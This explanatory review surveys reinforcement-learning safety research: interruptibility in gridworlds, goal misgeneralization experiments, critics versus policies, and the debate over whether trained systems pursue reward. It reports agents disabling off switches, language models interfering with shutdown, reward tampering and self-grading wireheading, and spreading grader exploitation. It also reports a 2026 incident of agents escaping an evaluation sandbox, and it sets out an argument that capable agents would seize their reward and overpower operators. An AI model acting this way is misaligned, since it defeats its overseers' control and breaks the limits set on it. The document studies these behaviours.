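To test the theory, Langlois and Everitt used two small grid tasks from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike and colleagues, 2017). In the off-switch task, as *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes it, one square on the way to the goal freezes the agent in half of all episodes, and a button off the direct path disables that square. The direct route scores 42 without an interruption, and the route via the button scores 38. An agent that includes interrupted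 episodes in its estimate expects at most 21 from the direct route, so it prefers the button. In the whisky task, drinking gives a small reward but makes many later moves random.

| Method | Learns about the policy that gathers the data? | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No (off-policy) | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Yes (on-policy) | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes (on-policy) | Yes | No |
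| Direct search (an evolution strategy) | Yes (on-policy) | Yes | No |

Leike and colleagues suggested that on-policy methods respond to interventions and off-policy methods ignore them. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it is on-policy but ignores interventions, as Q-learning does. Without interventions, the two versions of Sarsa are the same algorithm, because the action taken is always the one the policy chose. Predicting what a method will do requires knowing which next action its target contains.

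None of the four methods gets both tasks right, but a designer can change this by choosing which action the training records show. Suppose the drunken agent in the corridor chooses "on", and the record shows "on" even when the action that happened was "take". The estimate for "on" in that state then falls to 0.7, and Q-learning learns to refuse the whisky. If the records of the supervisor's interventions still show the action that happened, Q-learning continues to leave the button alone. Recording the chosen action treats the whisky's effect as part of the environment, which works only if the effect depends only on the policy's choice in the current state.

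In another experiment, where the supervisor relied on simulation, Langlois and Everitt again found that methods with the same reward learned different behaviour. They argued that lower reward can be preferable if it leaves a flaw visible.

### From small tables to large networks

Like the original proof for Q-learning, Langlois and Everitt's proofs assume a table of values and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. A supervisor can break the second condition by always blocking the same action, even if the agent explores at random. Even in these small grids, some runs of Virtual Sarsa switched between strategies late in training, probably because the step size was fixed.

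Small neural networks have mostly behaved as the theory predicts. Leike and colleagues trained A2C, an actor-critic method, and Rainbow, an improved DQN, in the off-switch task. A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not. In the whisky task, Rainbow drank the whisky, but a version with a Sarsa update did not.

The usual methods for training language models, such as PPO and GRPO, should behave more like A2C. They learn from the scores of episodes as they happened, so if an interrupted episode scores 0, the update makes the steps that led to the interruption less likely. This follows from the update rules, but large networks are more complicated than a table because updates in one situation change behaviour in others, and the model already has tendencies from its earlier training on text.

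A direct test would train the same large network under interruptions with two different targets and compare the results. The closest work since 2025 addresses other questions. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies methods that deliberately train an agent to avoid interventions. In one task, a supervisor stopped a simulated lander whenever it came down too fast near the ground. When trained only to avoid these stops, the lander never landed. Staying in the air also avoids being stopped, so this behaviour satisfied the training signal. When the researchers also kept the new policy close to an earlier, partly competent one, the lander completed the task.

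*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) examines drones whose policy network has a memory. After a temporary override, the memory held less usable information about the surroundings, and the drones collided more often once the policy regained control. Changing the memory's design cut these collisions by 74 per cent in simulation. So a policy that has not learned to resist interruptions may still act badly after one. A table of values does not have this problem, as long as the state contains everything relevant.

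For language models, the evidence comes from tests of finished systems. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which some leading models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to complete a task. An algorithm that counts lost reward could produce this behaviour, but so could imitation of human text, and testing the finished model can't show which one did.

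## Testing which goal a trained policy has learned

A reward can be correct and still not determine what the trained system will pursue in a new situation. Suppose the designer of the corridor wants the agent to leave by a door with a green sign, and during training that door is always at the right-hand end, in room 3. One policy heads for the sign and another always moves right. Both take the same actions in every training episode and have a return of 0.81 from room 1, so no learning algorithm can distinguish them by reward. If someone then moves the sign to the left-hand end, the two policies send the agent in opposite directions.

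The same is true of anything else that always accompanied the reward, such as the colour of the walls in room 3. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a general lemma that an agent may learn the wrong goal if its training environment fits several. Which goal it learns depends on what its network learns most easily, and partly on chance. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect a wrong goal to have the advantage if it relies on simpler features, or if the agent encounters it more often than the reward itself.

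### Wrong goals and lost skills

*Goal misgeneralization* means that a system keeps its trained skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the rewarded one. It differs from a loss of skill, where the system does nothing sensible.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that showed both failures. In a simulated landscape, the agent was trained to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. A partner that knew the order often accompanied it during training, and the agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of skill. When they instead replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. It did far worse than a policy that moves at random, even though its input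 included the rewards it had just received.

This is also different from specification gaming, in which an agent scores well on a flawed reward, as the boat in CoastRunners did. The sphere agent's reward was correct, but the agent scored badly on it. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the reward favoured. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a language model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps it had seen few harmful questions in training and learned to be informative whatever the question. But during training OpenAI had told the people judging its answers to put helpfulness first, so the reward may have favoured such answers. Shah and colleagues don't decide between these explanations.

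Langosco and colleagues turn the distinction between goals and skills into a calculation. It compares two explanations of a path τ that a policy took:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The test compares two explanations of a path, that the policy is pursuing a goal or that it is following a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is directly ahead. It scores each explanation by summing over the possible goals R or rules d, using the weight η that each one has before anyone sees the path. If the goal explanation scores higher and the reward is low, the policy has misgeneralized its goal. The researchers tried this on paths they had constructed in a small grid. For paths to the place where the goal used to be, the goal explanation was about eight million times as likely as the rule explanation. For aimless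 wandering, the rule explanation was more likely. In large environments the sums take too much computation, so experimenters use simpler measures.

Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Their provisional test is whether a little extra training or a better prompt gets it to do the task.

### Searching for a goal, or acting as if

Neither definition implies that the policy contains a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) is about a narrower case, *mesa-optimization*, in which a trained network itself searches for actions that achieve an objective it represents internally. This learned objective may differ from the reward used to train the network.

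In the corridor, an agent that follows a table with the entries "on", "on" and "on" behaves as if it wanted to reach the exit, but it doesn't search for a route. A program with a map and a description of the green sign could calculate the same three moves. Blocking the way to room 3 and opening a detour would distinguish the two, because the program would find the detour while the agent using the table would keep walking into the barrier.

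This test is less decisive with a large network, because after training on thousands of mazes the network may handle an unfamiliar one with general rules of thumb and no search. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. When they attribute a goal to an agent, they are describing what it does across many situations. That description is enough to predict the agent's behaviour in similar situations. It is less useful for predicting whether the agent would find a new means to the same end, which a policy that searches would be better able to do.

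### How to run the test

1. Name the rival goals that fit the training data.
2. Build situations in which those goals call for different actions, and change as little else as possible.
3. Check that the system still has its skills. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the researchers did so by measuring success on levels where the goals agree, and progress towards the wrong goal on levels where they conflict.
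4. Count how often the system follows each goal, and compare the counts with those of a policy that ignores the intended goal.

The last comparison matters because an agent can reach the intended goal by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested an agent that was supposed to collect a coin. It got the coin in 59 per cent of levels, but this is weak evidence that it was pursuing the coin, because a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.5 per cent.

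### CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right, next to a wall.

They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. As a baseline, the researchers calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. The trained agent missed the real coin less often, so the coin may have had some influence. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and found almost no difference in reward between visible and invisible coins.

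Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made agents go for it much more reliably, and a larger share helped further. In the repeat by Shah and colleagues, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

A similar experiment in a maze was less encouraging. An agent trained with cheese always in the top right corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed at varying positions in a region around the corner. These agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner was often empty by then. The amount of variation needed in training therefore depends on the task, and the designer has to think of the right kind in advance. The 100,000 CoinRun levels, for example, differed in almost everything except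 the coin's position.

Armstrong and colleagues at the company Aligned AI tried to correct the agent's goal without changing the original training. Their method, ACE, compares unlabelled images from 50 levels with displaced coins against the training data. It then proposes two reward functions that fit the training data, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person looks at an example of each and picks the coin reward. The agent then trains for another 100,000 steps on its own estimate of that reward. They tested the results on 50,000 levels.

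| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that only goes right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, averaging both reward functions | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.7% |

The repaired agent sometimes turned back for a coin that it had passed, which the ordinary agent did not do. It still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels, although the paper's subtitle describes the problem as solved. In some of those levels, the agent may have died on the way. The experiment had no comparison agent trained on displaced coins under the true reward, which would have helped to separate such deaths from failures to pursue the coin. The algorithm is also proprietary, and the experiment covered only one game.

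### Colour, shape and the random seed

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, which excluded mazes where the red line blocked the way. This suggests that the agent had learned to pursue colour rather than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that when the game shrank each image before passing it to the network, the lines disappeared about half the time, but the gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects, simplified the maze and trained more than 1,000 agents. They also found that an agent on its way to a yellow line accidentally stepped on an invisible second object about 20 per cent of the time. Reaching one object first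 in 80 per cent of mazes is therefore the strongest preference this test can show.

Most of the first 100 agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line. This is because a computer stores a yellow pixel as bright in the red and green channels and dark in the blue one. A network can therefore detect a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and nothing in the training favours one over the other. An agent that relies on the green channel can detect a green line and will seem to care about shape, while one that relies on the red channel will seem to care about colour.

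The agents were trained the same way and differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the sequence of levels. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A test result therefore applies to the network tested, and if the developer retrains it with another seed, someone has to repeat the test.

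### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers often train a system in several stages with different rewards, and a goal learned in an early stage can persist through later ones. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents, most of them first on one coloured shape and then on another. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

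The agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a single score for each agent, and in 90 per cent of held-back pairs the scores predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour in this study, the opposite of the 2022 result. The reversal is not very surprising, given the different objects and mazes and the results of the colour-channel experiments.

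Brown and Young use a simple model to explain the effect of training history. Each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the sum reaches a fixed level. Suppose the fixed level is 4, all feature values start at 0, and every feature is equally easy to learn.

| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
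| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In the second stage, red already contributes 2, so only 2 more are needed, and red and the ring split them equally. The ring ends up with 1, half the value it would have had on its own, while the cross keeps its 2 from the first stage. If the agent then chooses between a black cross and a black ring, and black is worth nothing, the cross leads by 1 point. Under the formula reward models use for comparisons, the agent picks the cross 73 per cent of the time, although its latest training was on a ring.

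The trained agents showed the same pattern. Old values persisted, and repeated features grew stronger and held back new ones. The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others. It was fitted to agents with one stage of training and predicted the choices of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences in the agents' choices. Each training sequence had only one random seed, which is a weakness given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, although the number of sequences partly makes up for this.

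### When a means becomes the goal

In the keys-and-chests game of Langosco and colleagues, the agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and opening one uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting, while the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which show how many it is carrying.

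The wrong goal is harder to state here, because "collect keys" leaves out that the agent also opened chests. For a version with at most three reachable chests, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* treats carrying more than three keys as a practical sign that the agent puts too much weight on keys.

Shah and colleagues produced the same kind of error by running an agent for longer episodes than it was trained on. The agent collected apples for reward, lost reward when a monster caught it, and could pick up shields that destroyed monsters. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always around. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters, then went on collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though shields had never given it a reward. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included time without monsters, did not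 make this mistake.

Advantages can explain both errors. Picking up a key while chests are plentiful, or a shield while monsters are near, leads to more reward later, so the action has a positive advantage and training makes it more likely. The advantage disappears when conditions change, but the trained policy does not recalculate it.

### The critic and the policy learned different goals

PPO trains a critic as well as a policy, and the critic outputs a number that anyone can read. If that number showed which goal the policy had learned, researchers would have less need for elaborate tests. Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun to check whether it does, with a policy and critic that shared the layers that process the image.

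They first gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin, and averaged its estimates. The values were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else. A visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage. So the critic's estimates, too, depended on the end of the level rather than the coin. Maps of which pixels affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

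So far, the critic and the policy could have had the same goal, because "get to the wall" and "keep moving right" lead to the same actions as long as the wall is solid. The researchers therefore made the wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin had always been in training. A policy with the critic's goal would have stopped there, or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right.

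Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic have different *inductive biases*, tendencies to learn some patterns more readily than others. The corridor illustrates how such a difference could arise. At γ = 0.9 the critic has to output 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for the three rooms, so it needs some cue for how close the exit is. The policy outputs "on" in all three, so it doesn't need to distinguish them. If a fourth room is added, this policy will probably output "on" there too, while the critic's estimate will depend on how much the new room looks like room 3.

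Anyone who had looked only at the critic's values would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. PPO uses its critic only in training, so even a perfect critic would not have solved the problem. A Q-learner's values do show which action it will take next in any given state, but finding out its goal still requires examining it in states where the rival goals conflict. The critic and policy disagreed in one game with one type of network, so we can't infer how often the two diverge, only that we can't assume they match without a test.

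### Looking inside the network

*Attribution* methods estimate how much each part of a network's activity contributes to its output. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton and colleagues traced the value estimate of a CoinRun agent back to a hidden layer and condensed that layer's activity into a small number of features. These features detect objects in the game, and an interactive display shows which objects in a frame raise the estimate and which lower it. The display also shows how the objects affect the policy, which is more relevant for predicting what the agent will do.

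Attribution is a good source of hypotheses about rival goals, but it can be hard to interpret. In the simpler attribution maps made by Langosco and colleagues, deadly buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the critic's estimate. The researchers concluded from the maps only that the wall seemed more important than the coin, and changed the level to find out more.

Language models can contain signals that look like those of reinforcement learning. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama 3 70B play a small game described in its prompt, with instructions to maximise reward. The model first chose left or right, which led to one of two states with no reward, and then made a second choice that gave a reward. Over 30 episodes it often learned the best choices, and its behaviour was closer to that of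 Q-learning than to that of a learner that considers only the next reward.

The researchers then trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature in the 34th of 80 layers had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error of a Q-learner fitted to the same game. An intervention gave stronger evidence than this correlation. Setting the feature to zero made Llama play considerably worse and less like a Q-learner, while removing the feature least related to the TD error did not make its play less like Q-learning.

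This is not evidence that Llama wants reward. The model learned within a single prompt, from rewards written there as text, and its weights did not change. According to Demircan and colleagues, it had been trained only to predict the next token. They also found similar features in a task with no reward, where Llama had to predict the next item in a random walk through a network of linked items. One feature correlated at 0.60 with the error signal for learning which items tend to follow which. TD-like signals may therefore help with prediction in general. The researchers had to train new autoencoders for each task, studied only one family of models, and found an imperfect match with Q-learning.

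### Tests on language-model agents

The test requires knowing the training reward and the training situations. Outsiders usually know neither for a large language model, and the model's goal typically comes from the prompt.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to move to a goal square on a text grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model reliably fetched the key first. The researchers then removed the door and left the key, and the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Some of those keys may just have been on its way, but 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a grid with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than in the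 same grid without a key.

This behavior resembles that of the keys-and-chests agent, but the explanation must be different, since nobody had trained the model on these grids. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from descriptions of games to associate keys with progress.

They also found that some apparent lapses came from mistakes about the grid. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. An agent that walks the wrong way may therefore have the right goal but a wrong picture of the grid, and someone who tests only its behaviour could mistake this for a different goal. However, the reconstruction is imperfect, and altering the model's activity in a single layer did not change its moves,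 so it isn't certain that the model acts on this picture.

Another option is to ask the agent what its goal is. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift in language-model agents, gave agents one goal and then exposed them to a competing one, such as profit versus low emissions when choosing shares. It asked them at the end what their goal was. Agents whose behaviour had drifted further generally stated a changed goal in a larger share of runs. When switching goals was the only pressure, agents that stated a changed goal nearly always named a mixture of the two. These statements seem somewhat informative, at least about goals that the agent has just read in its instructions.

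In both studies the goals came from prompts, so neither is a sound test of a goal learned through reward. A sound test would use reward to train several copies of one language model, with different random seeds. For some copies, a cue would always accompany the rewarded outcome during training, while for others the two would sometimes occur separately. The researchers would then separate the cue from the outcome and count how often each copy follows each one. They would also have to test the original model in the same way, since a preference for useless keys can exist before this training begins.

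## Judging whether a trained system pursues reward itself

The CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level because reaching the end and getting the reward had always gone together. Any system trained this way could also learn to pursue the reward itself, meaning the number that the learning algorithm uses or the approval of the grader that produces it, since this accompanies rewarded behavior in every task. Researchers disagree about how likely this is.

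Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Suppose room 2 of the corridor also has a button that makes the computer record a reward of 5 and ends the run, although the designers wanted the agent to leave through room 3. A reward optimizer would press the button, and it would stop going to room 3 if the designers stopped recording a reward there. The definition is about behaviour, so an agent can meet it without representing reward anywhere in its network.

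### The argument that capable agents will seek reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. People send the agent a large reward to show that something about the world satisfies them, and it has to work out what that something is. It may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

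In the corridor, one hypothesis is that leaving through room 3 counts, and the other is that the recorded number counts. Both fit every ordinary run perfectly. Only an experiment such as pressing the button would separate them, and since the learning algorithm does read the recorded number, the experiment would favour the second. The argument that a capable agent would try it, and that people could not stop it, has six premises:

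- the agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person does;
- it weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on the result;
- it has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis that its designers intended;
- an experiment that separates the hypotheses is possible and cheap;
- if no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it;
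- a sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker opponent, including the people who run it, if winning is possible at all.

A small calculation shows how the second and fourth premises work. Suppose the agent has N runs left, gets 1 from each ordinary run, and gives the recorded-number hypothesis a probability of only 1 per cent. If the hypothesis is right, pressing the button from now on yields 5N instead of N. If it is wrong, the agent expects to lose one run's reward and then go back to work. The expected gain from trying the button is

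$$0.01 \times 4N - 0.99 \times 1 = 0.04N - 0.99$$

The expected gain is positive when at least 25 runs remain. With 1,000 runs left, it is about 39, while an agent that plans for only ten runs would expect to lose 0.59. This is why the paper discusses myopia as one of the remedies.

The third premise is easier to doubt. Cohen concedes that it may fail for an agent that has only seen chess positions. For such an agent, "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a computer that simulates chess and stores the result in a memory cell. He expects the premise to hold for agents that work in the real world, since they need a detailed model of the world anyway.

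The agent in this argument is defined as one that plans to maximise reward. Turner objects that training a network with reward need not produce such an agent.

### Turner's reply

Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its responses to them. Training would strengthen a calculation about reward only if the network already made that calculation and it helped produce the action.

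A common counterargument is that because training selects for high reward, it must select for systems that seek reward. Turner answers that training selects equally for everything that reliably accompanies high reward, such as moving right in the corridor with the green sign. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet few people make that their main aim.

He also argues that an agent with another goal would have a reason to leave the button alone. A robot that already pursues clean floors and understands its own training can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons and leave the floors dirty. This assumes the robot learns to pursue clean floors before it learns about the button. Quintin Pope, whom Turner quotes, adds that such a robot might still seize the button to stop anyone from changing its goals. An observer would then see the robot take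 control of its reward, as Cohen and colleagues predict, but for a different reason.

Turner also argues that convergence proofs don't show that every learner will eventually find the reward button. Q-learning with a table does converge to the policy with the highest return, but the proofs require the agent to try every action in every state again and again. An agent in the real world can't do this, because trying every action even once would soon destroy it. If the proofs applied to people, and taking a drug on the other side of the world were extremely rewarding, the learning algorithm would pass the drug's value back step by step until everyone set off to get it.

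This shows that convergence theorems do not settle whether a trained system pursues reward. Reward-seeking could still be likely, because an agent needs to try only the rewarding exploit, not every action, and a language model can learn about its grader by reading.

Turner still expects capable agents to have some weaker goals related to reward, and he accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, would take control of its own reward. In September 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO.

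Cohen replied with the example of an agent placed in one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. It can do well only by finding out what produces reward in each game and then doing that, which amounts to deliberately optimising reward. Defenders of Turner's view answer that people play new games the same way, yet many people would not want points they got by cheating. So an agent may be good at working out what earns points without pursuing the recorded score by any available means.

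The two sides also disagree about what we can infer from people's behaviour. Turner treats people as reinforcement learners who mostly do not try to stimulate their own reward circuits. Cohen objects that people also have innate drives, so their behaviour is poor evidence about systems that learn their goals from reward alone.

### Which systems would press the button

The corridor's button shows differences between several designs that are all called "agents". In this example, each system has learned to go on from room 2, and its estimate for pressing the button starts at 0.

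| System | If it has never pressed the button | After it has pressed it once |
|---|---|---|
| Table of action values | presses only by random exploration | presses whenever it acts greedily |
| Policy without search | presses only if it happens to sample that action | more likely to press |
| Planner that predicts the recorded reward | presses | presses |
| Planner that applies its present reward function | does not press | does not press |
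| Planner that scores plans with a learned value function | depends on how the value function generalises | presses |
| Policy that has learned to plan | depends on the goal it plans for | depends on that goal; further training favours pressing |

With a step size of 0.5, one press raises the table's estimate for the button from 0 to 2.5, above the 0.9 for continuing. Full exploration guarantees that the agent will press the button. The agent then chooses reward over the task, even though it is only a table of numbers. Training with REINFORCE or PPO doesn't guarantee this result, because the policy may never sample the button.

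A planner can discover the button without first pressing it by accident. If its model of the environment includes the button and it looks for the plan with the highest recorded reward, it will press the button at the first chance. To prevent this, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose a design principle called *current-RF optimization* (RF means "reward function") in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. The planner judges imagined futures by the reward function it has now, not by what the computer would record after the button is pressed. The current function gives 0 for a run that ends at the button, so the planner scores higher by continuing. The principle does not correct mistakes in the reward function itself, so a boat that earns points for circling in a lagoon would still circle.

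An agent with a learned value function is harder to predict. Turner credits the researcher Steven Byrnes with observing that even experts loosely describe agents as planning to maximise future reward. In this design, a plan's score comes from a value function that past rewards have shaped. If the agent has never pressed the button, those rewards contain no information about it, so the agent may model the button's workings well and still give a low score to a plan to press it. But if a display in the corridor has always shown a 1 at the moment of reward, the value function may have learned to respond to the display, much as the CoinRun critic responded to the wall. A plan that makes the display show 5 could then score highly, and the agent would press the button without ever having tried it.

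### Policies that learn to plan

Critics argue from the last row of the table that no simple rule connects the training algorithm to what the trained system pursues. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two doors. The good door gives a reward of 1 on 80 per cent of tries and the bad door on 20 per cent, and the doors occasionally swap roles. Researchers train two networks on this task with REINFORCE. One has no memory and learns to choose the left door, which has recently been the good one. If the doors swap after training ends, it keeps choosing left.

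The other network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input. It changes doors after a run of failures, even though its weights no longer change. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the doors have just swapped, or odds of 1 to 999, and a failure at the left door is four times as likely if they have swapped than if they haven't. Five failures in a row multiply the odds by 4 to the power 5, or 1,024, which makes a swap slightly more likely than not. A network that switches after about five failures gets more reward than one that switches much earlier or later, so REINFORCE pushes the network towards switching at about that point.

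REINFORCE does no planning and has no model of the doors, but it has produced a network that behaves as if it had such a model and used it to get reward. Turner's 2023 note does not exclude this case, because REINFORCE is one of the methods it names. Conversely, a developer can replace a planner with a simple rule, such as "change doors after five failures", that produces the same behavior here without planning. A trained system's behavior depends on its architecture, its tasks and the amount of training as well as on the algorithm.

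In the original essay, Turner allowed that some training set-ups might produce reward optimizers, and his argument about things that accompany reward also applies to an inner planner. If the good door always leads outside, the network may be planning to get outside and using the reward only as evidence of which door leads there. To test whether it is pursuing the reward or the outside, experimenters could show it a reward of 1 after a door that visibly leads nowhere.

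Turner also mentioned a reason a trained system might pursue reward. When a system trains on a wide range of tasks, each task strengthens the skills particular to it, but all of them could strengthen reasoning about reward. This matters more for language models than for a robot that only picks up rubbish.

### Turner's later position

By 2025 language models were cheating on tests often enough that readers asked Turner whether reward was the target after all. He replied that "reward hacking" covers two different things, specification gaming and reward optimization. A model is gaming the specification if it stores the expected test outputs in its program instead of writing the function it was asked for. Reward optimization would mean raising the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the recorded score. Turner classes nearly all the observed cheating as specification gaming.

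He did withdraw one argument. In 2022 he had assumed that a system would know nothing about reward early in training, and that other goals would be in place by the time it found out. Language models have read about reward before this training starts, so some reasoning about it may be there for the algorithm to strengthen from the first step. They have also read that clever AI systems always try to get reward, and may act out that description. Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. He would accept that he was wrong if a published result showed a system that met all of these conditions:

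- it chooses reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70 per cent of the time, in varied tasks;
- the behaviour comes from standard training by reward, not from instructions to maximise reward or from examples of doing so;
- the system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

A second prediction is harder to refute, because someone would also have to show that the behaviour does not come from imitating text about AI, perhaps by reproducing it in a model that was never trained on such text.

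The third condition goes beyond the 2022 definition. A system that always served its grader at the expense of its users, but never tampered with anything, could meet the first two conditions without disproving the prediction. For anyone worried mainly about such a system, the prediction is less reassuring than it first sounds.

A model's written reasoning also does not settle whether it pursues reward itself. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may be using a loose phrase for doing well, repeating what it has read about AI, treating reward as a means to something else, or pursuing reward as an end.

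### Experiments on tampering and self-grading

In the best-known experiment on reward tampering, published in 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained versions of the company's language model Claude on a series of tasks that invited increasingly serious specification gaming. They then gave the models a chance to edit their own reward function. The models did so in a small fraction of 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials, though accounts of the exact number differ.

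Turner counts this in his favour, and it is some evidence that gaming does not automatically lead a model to pursue the reward signal. But the count could be low because the models have no interest in the reward function, because they never thought of editing it, or because earlier training taught them that such edits are forbidden. The models are also more than two years old, and their successors have had much more training by reward.

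Tampering can also arise without any interest in reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), researchers trained models that graded their own answers. Wireheading means taking control of one's own reward signal. When the model's grade was its reward, reward rose faster than accuracy and often reached its maximum. When the model still graded itself but its reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, reward and accuracy stayed linked.

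The update rule can explain this result by itself. If a model's grades average 0.6 and it happens to give itself a 1, the advantage is +0.4 however bad the answer was, so training makes high grades more common. A model with no representation of reward would learn the same habit. The experiment is good evidence that models should not set their own rewards, but it can't show that the model was pursuing reward.

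### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of models that had learned to exploit their graders during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites it among the evidence that training on open cheating increases misbehaviour in situations unlike the training tasks. A second Anthropic study, from August 2026, similarly found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

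The models may have learned to pursue the grader's approval as something separate from the task, or they may have learned the general role of a system that breaks rules. A technique called *inoculation prompting* gives some support to the second explanation. Developers tell the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, and Højmark and colleagues report that this partly prevents the misbehaviour from spreading. The exploit still earns the reward, so the difference must come from how the model interprets what it is doing. But a model that pursued approval might also behave better after such instructions, because what its developers wanted and what the grader rewarded would no longer conflict.

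### The incidents and cheating tests of 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped the controlled environment of a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. InternetUA gives the usual explanation, that the agents were looking for the evaluation's answers. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning and reported in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

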